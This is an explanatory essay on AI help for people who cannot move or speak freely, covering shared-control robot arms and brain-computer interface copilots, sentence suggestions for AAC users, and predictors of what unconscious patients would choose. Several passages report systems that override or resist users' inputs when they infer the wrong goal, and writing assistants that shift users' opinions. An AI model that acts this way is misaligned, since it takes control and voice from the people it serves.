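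As a rough calculation, suppose a BCI sends one left-or-right signal at a time and 80% of its signals are correct. Each signal then carries about 0.28 bits. Steering the hand through 20 small steps, each in any of six directions, takes 52 bits, or at least 186 signals on average. Picking one of eight objects takes only 3 bits, or about 11 signals.

### Guessing the target and blending the movements

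So the machine needs much less from her if it only has to work out the target. It keeps a list of possible targets, compares her first movements with the way someone would move towards each one, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Then it combines her movement with its own:

$$a = \alpha\,a_R + (1-\alpha)\,a_H$$

Here $a_H$ is the movement she commands, $a_R$ is the movement the machine computes for the most likely target, and α is the weight given to the machine's movement, between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) call this policy blending in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*.

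The weight usually rises with the machine's confidence. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) examines a rule that gives the machine no weight when all *n* targets are equally likely and full weight when it is certain of one. The weight is α = (*nP* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *P* is the probability the machine assigns to the most likely target.

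Suppose there are two targets on the list and the machine thinks she wants a cup to the left. Her joystick is pointing straight ahead, and both movements have a speed of 10 cm per second:

| Belief in the cup | Machine's weight α | Speed ahead (cm/s) | Speed to the left (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

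In the lower rows, the arm helps her a lot if she wants the cup and a spasm pushed the joystick forward, but if she wants something straight ahead, it moves away from that object.

A machine that waits until one target is fairly certain gives no help early on, when the user may need it. Javdani and colleagues instead had the machine plan for all the listed targets at once, weighting each by its probability. If the cup and the plate are both on the left, the arm can start moving left before the machine has determined which one the user wants.

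*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a program that works without a list of targets. The program learns from practice how good each action is. Its score combines known terms, such as not crashing, with the user's report of success or failure. It discards actions that fall below a threshold and carries out the remaining action closest to the user's command. This resembles the action sets in the wildfire game, except that the machine makes the final choice.

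Reddy and colleagues kept the program's actions close to the user's command because people steer by watching what their own inputs do, and those inputs get worse if a machine keeps ignoring them. In a test with 12 people playing a moon-landing video game, the program substantially increased successful landings and reduced crashes. Another four people tried it on a real quadrotor drone.

### Brain signals with a copilot

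Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the best-known recent test with a disabled user. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people wore a cap that recorded their brain activity through the scalp. Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. One program translated the signals into movement, and a second, the copilot, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it.

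In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions, while a camera sent images to the copilot. Everyone finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which carries the publisher's press release, puts his cursor performance with the copilot at 3.9 times his performance without it. The other participants improved 2.1-fold.

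These gains are large, but only one participant was paralyzed, and his paralysis affected his legs. Someone who cannot move her arms might produce different signals or tire sooner. The researchers also told participants where to move the cursor and the blocks, so the set of possible goals was small and fixed. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the challenge is to identify the goal, and that the movements that follow are often quite stereotyped once it is known. Identifying the goal would be harder in a kitchen, where a person could want to do many more things.

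No larger trial of a BCI copilot with disabled users seems to have followed. Earlier work used electrodes implanted in the brain. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reported better grasping. A review, *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, describes a man with a spinal cord injury who used two robot arms to feed himself with a knife and fork. His brain signals controlled some movements and a program carried out the others. He completed 85% of the two-handed tasks.

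A better signal also reduces how much the system has to infer. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, an implant let a man paralyzed in all four limbs control three groups of virtual fingers in four independent directions of movement and reach 76 targets a minute. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in 2026, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years to control his computer and speak at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job.

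UCLA's announcement says that the risks and costs of surgery outweigh the current benefits of implants. That claim is harder to accept after such a result, but the result comes from one man, and many people will still not want brain surgery or be able to get it.

### When the target is not on the list

Suppose the system's list of possible goals contains only a cup and a plate, but the user wants to open the oven. She moves the robot hand towards the oven. That movement is unlikely for either listed goal, with a likelihood of 0.02 if she wanted the cup and 0.002 if she wanted the plate. The system started with equal belief in both, so its belief in the cup rises to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.002), or 91%.

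Both explanations are poor, but the probabilities have to add up to one over the listed targets, so the less poor one gets nearly all of the belief. If the list had included the oven, with a likelihood of 0.4 for the same movement, the result would be very different:

| Target | Likelihood of her movement | Belief without the oven listed | Belief with the oven listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
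| Plate | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Oven | 0.4 | – | 0.95 |

More evidence makes the problem worse. After a second movement with the same likelihoods, the system without the oven on its list assigns a 99% probability to the cup. Under the rule in the blending example, its weight rises from 0.82 after the first movement to 0.98, so she has almost no control.

Zurek and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation when they steered an arm along an ideal path to a target that was not on its list. The system's belief in one of the listed targets quickly rose to 1, and weighting control by that belief would have left the user with none. The block-building robot failed for a different reason, because the right shape was on its list but the person's move could not single it out.

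### Checking whether any target fits

Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to measure how well each target explains the movement before comparing it with the others. They use β from the softmax rule, which says how consistently a person acts on her goal. Most earlier systems fixed it at 1. Their program estimates it separately for each target, in its simplest form as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{t\,k}{2D}$$

where *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of directions she controls, and *D* is the detour: the extra cost of her path, completed as well as possible from here, compared with the best path from the start. The machine's weight is then 1 − 1/β̂, or zero if β̂ is below 1.

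Suppose her path has ten steps and she controls three directions of movement. If the path's detour cost for the cup is 1.5, β̂ is 10 and the machine gets a weight of 0.9. If the cost is 30, β̂ is 0.5 and she keeps full control, even if the cup fits her path better than any other target. When β̂ is low for every target, the program can ask her to demonstrate the new task and add what it learns to its list.

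Eleven people from a university campus tried this with a simulated arm, which they moved by pressing keys. On a task the program knew, it did about as well as ordinary blending and better than no help. On two unknown tasks, reaching a new target and pouring from a cup, it was significantly more accurate than ordinary blending and took people less effort, because it did not interfere. Ordinary blending sometimes dragged the cup to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring. The arm moved smoothly even then, and ordinary blending scored well on the study's measure of efficiency. After five demonstrations of each task, the new program also reduced people's effort compared with no help.

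This remedy may fail the people who need it most. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator who wants a known target can look like someone doing a new task. A tremor adds detours whatever the target is, so a user with a bad tremor could lose the machine's help because her movements are hard to read. Designers could record each person's usual β̂ on familiar tasks and treat only a drop below it as a sign of a missing goal, but nobody has shown that this works with disabled users.

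### Adding targets during the task

Another remedy is to keep changing the list of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about something hidden, reweights them as evidence arrives and replaces them with new ones. Here, each guess is a possible goal, such as "open the oven".

The program gives a language model a description of the scene and the goals the user has already completed or rejected, then prompts it many times in parallel to suggest what she might want next. It groups answers that mean the same thing, stops once at most 5% of the answers have come up only once, and discards those. For example, if 40 answers include 30 for opening the oven, eight for picking up the cup and two one-off ideas, the program starts with a 79% belief (30/38) that she wants to open the oven and a 21% belief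 that she wants to pick up the cup.

The program then updates these estimates according to how closely her joystick movements line up with the arm's planned movement for each goal. If her movements point away from all the planned ones, the program gives her full control and requests new goals.

This puts the oven on the list if the language model suggests it, and the model is more likely to suggest ordinary goals than strange ones. If a user wants to put a sponge in the microwave, the program may discard that goal as a one-off. The test for a missing goal is also lenient. A movement counts as pointing away from a goal only if it is more than 90 degrees off the direction to that goal, so a user who steers 60 degrees to one side of the cup can still appear to want it.

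Fu and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the machine's weight at zero until the belief in one goal passes 0.8, and then raising it only to 0.1. In the blending example, a weight of 0.1 turns the arm about six degrees from where she is steering. She also opens and closes the hand herself.

In the user study, 12 people from the campus, with an average age of 22, used a joystick to do tabletop tasks with a real robot arm. They steered without help, with the new method, and with two other recent systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS blends the user's movements with those of a large pre-trained robot model, while CASPER infers the task and then carries it out by itself.

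In two of the three scenes, the new method succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. In the third, it began with no skills for the tasks, so people had to steer through everything themselves the first time. A language model then wrote skills based on their movements, and by the third attempt they succeeded every time, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Success and total time were about the same as when people steered without help, but people spent less of that time working the joystick.

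### Speed and obedience

Eleven of the 12 participants liked Fu and colleagues' method best, and the other preferred no help. The method was no faster than doing the task themselves, but it saved them effort. Eight ranked SAPS last, even though it was the only system they could tell their goal to in words. Some said that it "often resisted their inputs". Others complained that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

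The two disliked systems were also slower and less successful, so we can't tell from this study whether speed or obedience explains people's preferences. A comparison of Javdani and colleagues' method with ordinary blending came closer to answering that question. Their method was faster and needed less input, but opinions were mixed because some people wanted to keep more control and others wanted to finish sooner. Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which systems that switched between the user's commands and the robot's frustrated users and reduced their sense of agency, the feeling that they themselves were causing the movement.

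People are also dissatisfied when a program only follows their commands. When Zurek and colleagues' program encountered an unknown task and returned full control to participants, they rated it poorly for understanding and usefulness, as they did the alternatives. Their ratings improved only after the program had learned to help.

A healthy student with a joystick can always finish the task by hand, so help that resists her is mostly a nuisance. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not move the blocks at all without the copilot, so he might accept a good deal of interference. But the man with the finger implant named flying a quadcopter as his first priority, and a copilot that flew it for him would have taken away the activity he wanted. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their own user study that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user,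 and on the particular user. The best way to do this seems to be to let each person set an upper limit on the machine's share and change it from task to task.

### Overriding with a weak signal

A user can correct the arm only after she notices that it has the wrong target. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that most systems never show her what they have inferred. She may keep steering when she could stop, or notice a mistake only when the arm has moved well off course and needs a large correction. The paper proposes that the arm exaggerate its movement towards the inferred target so that she can recognise the target early. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) argues that motion alone may not reveal the inference, and tests visual and sound signals with 25 people.

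Once she has noticed, she needs to be able to override the machine. If she steers directly away from the cup at full speed, she can stop the arm's approach only if her weight (1 − α) is at least as large as the machine's (α), so α can be at most one half. At 0.82, the arm would still approach the cup at 6.4 cm per second.

A weaker signal lowers the limit. If a BCI gets her direction right 80% of the time and sends the opposite command otherwise, the wrong commands cancel an equal number of right ones, and her average pull is 60% of full speed. She can then cancel the machine's pull only if α is at most 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. At Fu and colleagues' weight of 0.1, she could do so with a signal that was right only 56% of the time.

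A good system will also treat her resistance as evidence that she doesn't want the cup. But if the oven is still missing from its list of possible goals, the system can only shift probability to the other goals on the list, and the arm may turn towards the plate instead.

Arguably, she still has final authority, because she can correct each bit of movement as it happens. This is reasonable at a weight of 0.1 in an open space. At higher weights, she has to override the machine with the same signal it has just misread, so the override works least well for people with the weakest signals. It also comes too late if the arm has already knocked over a hot drink. A separate stop switch helps if she has any other reliable movement, such as a blink. A carer can hold a second switch, though the carer then has some of the authority.

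Even if she has only the one signal, the arm can pause before a risky step so that she can approve or refuse it. With a BCI that is right 80% of the time, taking the majority of five yes-or-no signals gives the correct answer 94% of the time, if the errors are independent. Collecting five signals is too slow for every small movement, but it would let her refuse before the arm picks up the hot drink.

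## Phrase suggestions for people who cannot speak

Some people who can neither speak nor use their hands type with their eyes, and a computer reads the text aloud. To save them typing, a language model can suggest whole sentences. The computer doesn't speak a suggestion until the user picks it, so unlike users of shared control, she can refuse it. But she then has to type the sentence herself, which can take a minute.

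People who cannot speak can use aids known as augmentative and alternative communication, or AAC. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and notes that text-based AAC can be as slow as two. Some users select letters on a screen by looking at them, using an eye tracker. Others have only a switch and may have to use it several times for one letter.

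### One exchange

In SpeakFaster, a system built mainly at Google, the user types only the first letter of each word. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, give the example of someone who wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom":

1. She types "ishpitb". The program sends these letters to a language model, along with the conversation so far.
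2. The model returns the five most likely sentences.
3. If hers is among them, she selects the speaker button next to it and the computer says it.
4. If one is nearly right, such as "I saw him play in the backyard", she selects "backyard". A second model then offers other words that begin with *b* and fit the sentence.
5. If none is close, she spells out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the first model tries again.

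In the worst case she spells every word, so there is no sentence she can't enter.

The model relies heavily on what the other person has just said. In simulations, it could work out about two thirds of sentences from their initials alone when it had the earlier conversation, and about half as many when it didn't. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) shows why with the initials AGUOT, which could stand for "a good use of time" or "always get up on time". The device has to listen to the other person to get this context in a spoken conversation.

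### Keystrokes and speed

With a simulated user who made no mistakes, SpeakFaster saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for an ordinary predictive keyboard. Cai and colleagues also tested it on 19 people who did not use AAC and typed on a phone. They needed far fewer keystrokes than with the ordinary keyboard but were no faster overall. On average, they were 13% faster when copying set dialogues and 10% slower when making up their own replies.

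Two men with ALS, both experienced at typing with their eyes, gained more:

| | Usual keyboard (words per minute) | SpeakFaster (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| First man, set dialogues | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man, his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain on his own replies could be due to chance. The comparison for the second man is also rough, because his usual speed was measured over six months of daily life and his SpeakFaster speed over 27 phrases in test conversations.

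The difference between the two groups comes from how long a keystroke takes. The first man needed between 3.5 and 5 seconds for each one. Picking the right sentence from the suggestions took him about 13 seconds in the set dialogues, as long as typing three or four letters, and usually saved him from typing many more. A phone user types a letter in about half a second, so reading five sentences can easily take more time than it saves. A newer language model would probably put the right sentence on the list more often, but the user would still have to read the list.

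### When a near miss is good enough

Suppose a friend asks an AAC user when to visit. The user wants to reply "Please come after lunch", because she dislikes having company while a carer feeds her. The program suggests "Please come at lunch", whose words have the same initials. At four words a minute, roughly the first man's speed on his usual keyboard, typing her own sentence would take 60 seconds, while accepting the suggestion would take 5.

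She will therefore accept the suggestion whenever the lost meaning matters less to her than saving 55 seconds of effort. If she would type for at most 30 seconds to avoid a lunchtime visit, she accepts, and the friend arrives while she is eating.

The sentence she chose doesn't say what she meant, even though she understood both sentences, chose sensibly between them, and wasn't misled or pressured. Someone who can talk would correct even a trivial difference, because saying the four words takes under two seconds.

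The effort of correcting a prediction also varies during the day. Frisch and colleagues cite evidence that correcting errors can take up most of a user's time, and they expect tired users to accept longer predictions more readily. The same woman might refuse "at lunch" in the morning and accept it in the evening, when she is tired.

The best remedy is to make corrections quicker, as SpeakFaster does by letting the user replace a single word. If changing "at" to "after" brings her total time to only 20 seconds, accepting the near miss saves her just 15 seconds, and she will make the correction. Replacing one word doesn't help if the suggestion is wrong in several places.

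A test that measures only words per minute would count a sentence as a success even if it only came close to what the user meant. Frisch and colleagues propose recording when users accept such sentences and when they feel they have to edit them. In longer studies, users could review their own logs and rate how well each sentence matched what they wanted to say.

### What an accepted sentence reveals

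The near miss can do further harm if the program learns from it. Many programs could treat an accepted sentence as one the user likes, and suggest similar ones more often. Whether this is justified depends on how much effort accepting saved her. With the softmax choice rule, the chance that she accepts is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - m)}}$$

where *s* is the number of seconds that accepting saves and *m* is the loss of meaning, measured in the seconds of effort she would spend to avoid it.

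Suppose the program gives equal probability to two possibilities. Either she likes visits at lunch, so *m* is 0, or she wants them after lunch, so *m* is 30. With a β of 0.1, its belief that she likes visits at lunch changes like this:

| What the program assumes | *s* | Belief after one acceptance | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting saves no effort | 0 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| The alternative is to type the sentence | 55 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
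| The alternative is a quick correction | 15 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

If the alternative is typing the sentence, she accepts "at lunch" 92% of the time even though she wants the visit after lunch. A program that ignores the effort of typing would soon assign a probability near 1 to the wrong preference. It would then rank "at lunch" higher for the next friend who asks, and treat each further acceptance as more evidence for that preference.

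In the second row, the program takes into account that nearly anyone would accept the suggestion to save 55 seconds, so it learns almost nothing from an acceptance. This prevents the false conclusion but doesn't reveal what she wanted. In the third row, an acceptance is again good evidence of what she wanted, because she would probably have made the correction if she had minded. Making corrections easy therefore improves both what she says and what the program learns.

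The program also needs accurate values for *s* and β, which change as she gets tired. If it underestimates her effort, it will count exhaustion as approval. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a user who likes a sentence and one who is too tired to change it may behave the same way.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) records how often its lead author, an AAC user, accepted suggestions from a language model trained on seven months of his own messages. Over three months of use, he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. In 114 of those 153, he accepted every suggested word, which the researchers see as a sign that the model matched what he meant.

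That inference is safer for him than for someone who types by gaze, because he types about 31 words a minute on a phone and loses little time by ignoring a suggestion. Even so, he once accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses" although he had not at first intended to say it. The ending was accurate and he was happy with it, but no one could tell from his log alone that the idea had come from the model.

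### Voice, authorship and privacy

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tried suggestions from a language model. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort but wanted them to reflect their own way of talking. Some suggestions were too formal for the situation, according to a University of Maryland article (Borgula, *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, 2023). Participants took pride in their words being their own, and they worried about where their personal information would be stored.

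Training a model on one person's messages helps it match that person's style. The model in *I, Robot?* switched between English and Argentine Spanish as its user does, and it produced slang that he would have chosen himself. But collecting the training data changed how he spoke. Because he knew the app stored everything, he began to avoid swearing and dark jokes, and once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The researchers then removed 269 messages as potentially offensive, so the model learned from messages that were more polite than the way he talks to his friends.

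It also suggested phrases that mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work. Because he shows people his phone as he types, they could read suggestions he had not accepted, and some mistook them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." *Let's look before we leap*, a conference abstract from the AAC software company AssistiveWare, lists unfair judgements about authorship among AAC users' concerns.

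In interviews for *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), six AAC users said they had come to like their synthetic voices but rarely felt the voices were fully their own. A model that also chooses their words could make their speech sound even less like them.

People give up some control when speed matters enough. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024), five AAC users tried four programs that helped them make jokes during a conversation. The simplest program wrote a joke without guidance from the user, and two of the four people who tried it liked it best. When the researcher asked one woman what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let the program reply that it was "strangely delicious". She said of the suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Another participant asked the same program for new jokes at least 24 times and used only three, editing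 each one first.

### Whether suggestions change the writer

Larger experiments support her remark, though their participants were not AAC users. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people online to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

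*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews with a predictive text program that favoured positive words, and more negative reviews with one that favoured negative words. Longer suggestions may influence people more than single words do. This matters for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) because suggesting whole sentences saves users the most effort.

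Being able to reject suggestions only partly protects people from being influenced by them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. Someone may agree with all five suggested replies and never think of a sixth that she would have come up with alone. *Reactive Writers* notes that it can't strictly establish cause, and the assistant it studied was deliberately opinionated.

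These results could overstate the influence on AAC users, because suggestions for ordering lunch don't favor one side of a debate, and a person who takes pride in her words may be reluctant to accept suggested ones. They could also understate it, because an AAC user who rejects a suggestion has much more typing to do than most participants in these experiments. No experiment seems to have measured whether months of accepting suggested sentences change an AAC user's opinions.

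### Why speed can give a person more control

A suggested sentence may differ from the one the user would have typed, but in a real conversation she may not get to finish typing. People change the subject or answer for her, and a doctor may turn to her carer. An imperfect sentence that she has chosen can give her more say in what happens than silence or somebody else's guess.

An AAC user who typed at the first man's speeds in the set dialogues could say about 40 words in a ten-minute appointment with her usual keyboard and about 65 with SpeakFaster. The extra 25 words could be enough to ask about a side effect or refuse a treatment. Speed also affects how others treat her. *Why So Serious?*, by Weinberg and colleagues, cites research in which people judged an AAC user's competence partly by how well her timing matched theirs. Preparing sentences beforehand helps, but Cai and colleagues point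 out that it sacrifices spontaneity.

This is a strong argument for offering suggestions and letting users decide when to see them. It is a much weaker argument for accepting phrases that are only close to what the user means when the subject is medicine, money or consent, where one wrong word can matter more than a minute's delay. In such cases the other person can help by offering choices. The friend could ask "During lunch, or once you've finished?", which takes two seconds to say, and she could answer with a single selection.

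## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

An unconscious patient can't say what she wants, so whoever decides for her has to work out what she would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

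### Deciding as the patient would have decided

People can write an *advance directive*, which sets out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Most never do, and no directive covers every situation. When there is no clear guidance, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, a person who decides for the patient. If the patient did not choose a surrogate, the law ranks her relatives.

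Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate has to make the decision that the patient would have made if she were able, even if he would prefer a different one. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a question about what she would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that the right choice is the one she would have made. A computer can help only with predicting what she would have decided.

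The main alternative is the *best interests* standard, under which the decider chooses what would most promote the patient's overall well-being. Her preferences matter here too. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using AI predictions of patients' preferences to improve these decisions.

### How often relatives guess right

Because unconscious patients can't say whether their surrogates were right, researchers ask people who can still answer what they would want in imagined situations, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Those chosen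 by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

Later evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It also lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate, so findings on the effect of discussion are not all consistent.

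Surrogates also tend to be overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% predicted their partner's answer correctly, but more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Still, those who felt surer were right more often.

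Surrogates often assume that the patient shares their preferences, so some of their mistakes are biased toward what they want themselves. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of relatives but 37.2% of patients gave priority to living longer. Independence in daily life mattered to 65.1% of relatives and 88.1% of patients.

A high score can also hide how little a surrogate knows. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates were 96% accurate about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Of the five patients who refused the drug, surrogates identified one. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

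$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and surrogates each answer yes. With $p_o = 0.96$ and $p_e = 0.951$, kappa is only 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

### Predicting from similar people

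Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a computer could do as well by looking at what most people want. Their single rule, based on American polls, predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. The rule used only the patient's prognosis, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.

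In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and what they would want in many imagined medical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. If a patient became unable to decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition and get a probability that she would want a given treatment.

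Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested three ways to use such a prediction. The doctor could share it with the surrogate, who would still decide. The prediction could replace the surrogate. Or people could state in their advance directives which of these two uses they preferred. Rid and Wendler's predictor is mainly meant to help surrogates and doctors decide together.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

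Critics objected that S is not an average young woman, and that a decision about her should depend on her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a *personalised* predictor, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text written by or about one person. Developers could give S's medical records more influence than, say, her shopping history by repeating them more often during training.

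| | Based on similar people | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected beforehand | A large survey of other people | The patient's emails, posts, health records, questionnaire answers and choices between imagined treatments |
| Added when a decision is needed | Her characteristics and condition | Her condition, and sometimes what her relatives know |
| Output | The probability that she would want a treatment | What she would probably want, how strongly and with what certainty, and how she would want others to decide |
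| Who sees it | Doctor and surrogate | Doctor and surrogate |

Ideally, the patient would have agreed while she was well to have a predictor built from her data, and said which data to leave out. If she had not, her surrogate could consent for her. The developers could also use only public material, go ahead without consent, or not build the predictor. Earp and colleagues take no position on which of these is right.

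A personalised predictor could also give reasons. It might cite an email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could then find the email and judge it for themselves. This check matters because a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, as the earlier experiments on biased prompts showed.

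Prediction is harder when a patient wrote little about illness. The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that the program might then fall back on the views most common in its original training text, so its predictions would not really be personalised. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how much weight the program gives the personal data, and that only tests can show whether this is enough.

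### Tests on resuscitation and other choices

Those tests have barely begun. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet completed and tested a prototype of their own design.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and others, comes closest so far to predicting what an unconscious patient would choose. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. Accuracy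 reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

That is a real improvement, but the gain over a simpler baseline is small. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so always predicting yes would have been right that often. The partners in that sample could also answer "don't know". If the comparison counted those answers as mistakes, it understated how accurate the partners would have been if forced to guess.

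In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, using 50 computer-generated cancer patients based on real patients' responses. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, it saw only five choices and was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

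Predictions were more accurate in Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five. The abstract reports no simpler baseline, such as always choosing the kidney that would work longest. A statistical model produced the synthetic patients' choices, so they are likely to be more regular than real patients' choices.

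Earp and colleagues are more hopeful about a project by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, and the researchers built a simulation of each person from the interview. The simulations predicted people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But if people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations match only 0.85 × 80% = 68% of them, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with medicine.

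### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Suppose 100 patients are in the same condition, and 70 would refuse a treatment while 30 would want it. A program that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the average surrogate, but it is wrong about all 30 patients who would want the treatment.

| Method | Right about the 70 who would refuse | Right about the 30 who would want it | Accuracy | Harm |
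|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict refusal | 70 | 0 | 70% | 90 |
| Always predict that they want it | 0 | 30 | 30% | 70 |
| Ask relatives, who are right about 68% of each group | 48 | 20 | 68% | 52 |

The last column counts 3 for each patient who does not get a treatment she wanted and 1 for each who gets a treatment she would have refused. The relatives are less accurate than the program, but they do the least harm by this measure because they recognise most of the patients who want treatment.

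Combining the two sources does not raise accuracy in this example. If a relative reports that the patient would want treatment, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.68}{0.3 \times 0.68 + 0.7 \times 0.32} = 0.48$$

Refusal is still slightly more likely, so a program designed only to be right as often as possible would overrule every relative who asked for treatment. With the harms weighted three to one, however, treatment is the better choice whenever the chance that she wants it is above 25%, so the decision would follow the relative's view.

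A predictor should therefore give a probability, because a yes or no would hide a judgement about which mistake is worse. People disagree about that judgement. According to the polls that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, most Americans consider it as bad as death, or worse, to be permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. For a patient like S, many of them might weigh the harms the other way round.

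Even a much more accurate program would make most of its mistakes about people whose wishes are unusual for their group. It might be wrong every time about someone whose faith leads her to want treatment in a permanent coma. Telling her family that the method works for most people like her would not justify the mistake, because substituted judgment concerns what *she* would have chosen. A correct result is also not enough to show respect for a patient, since a doctor could reach one by tossing a coin, without considering the patient's wishes at all.

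### Nobody to ask

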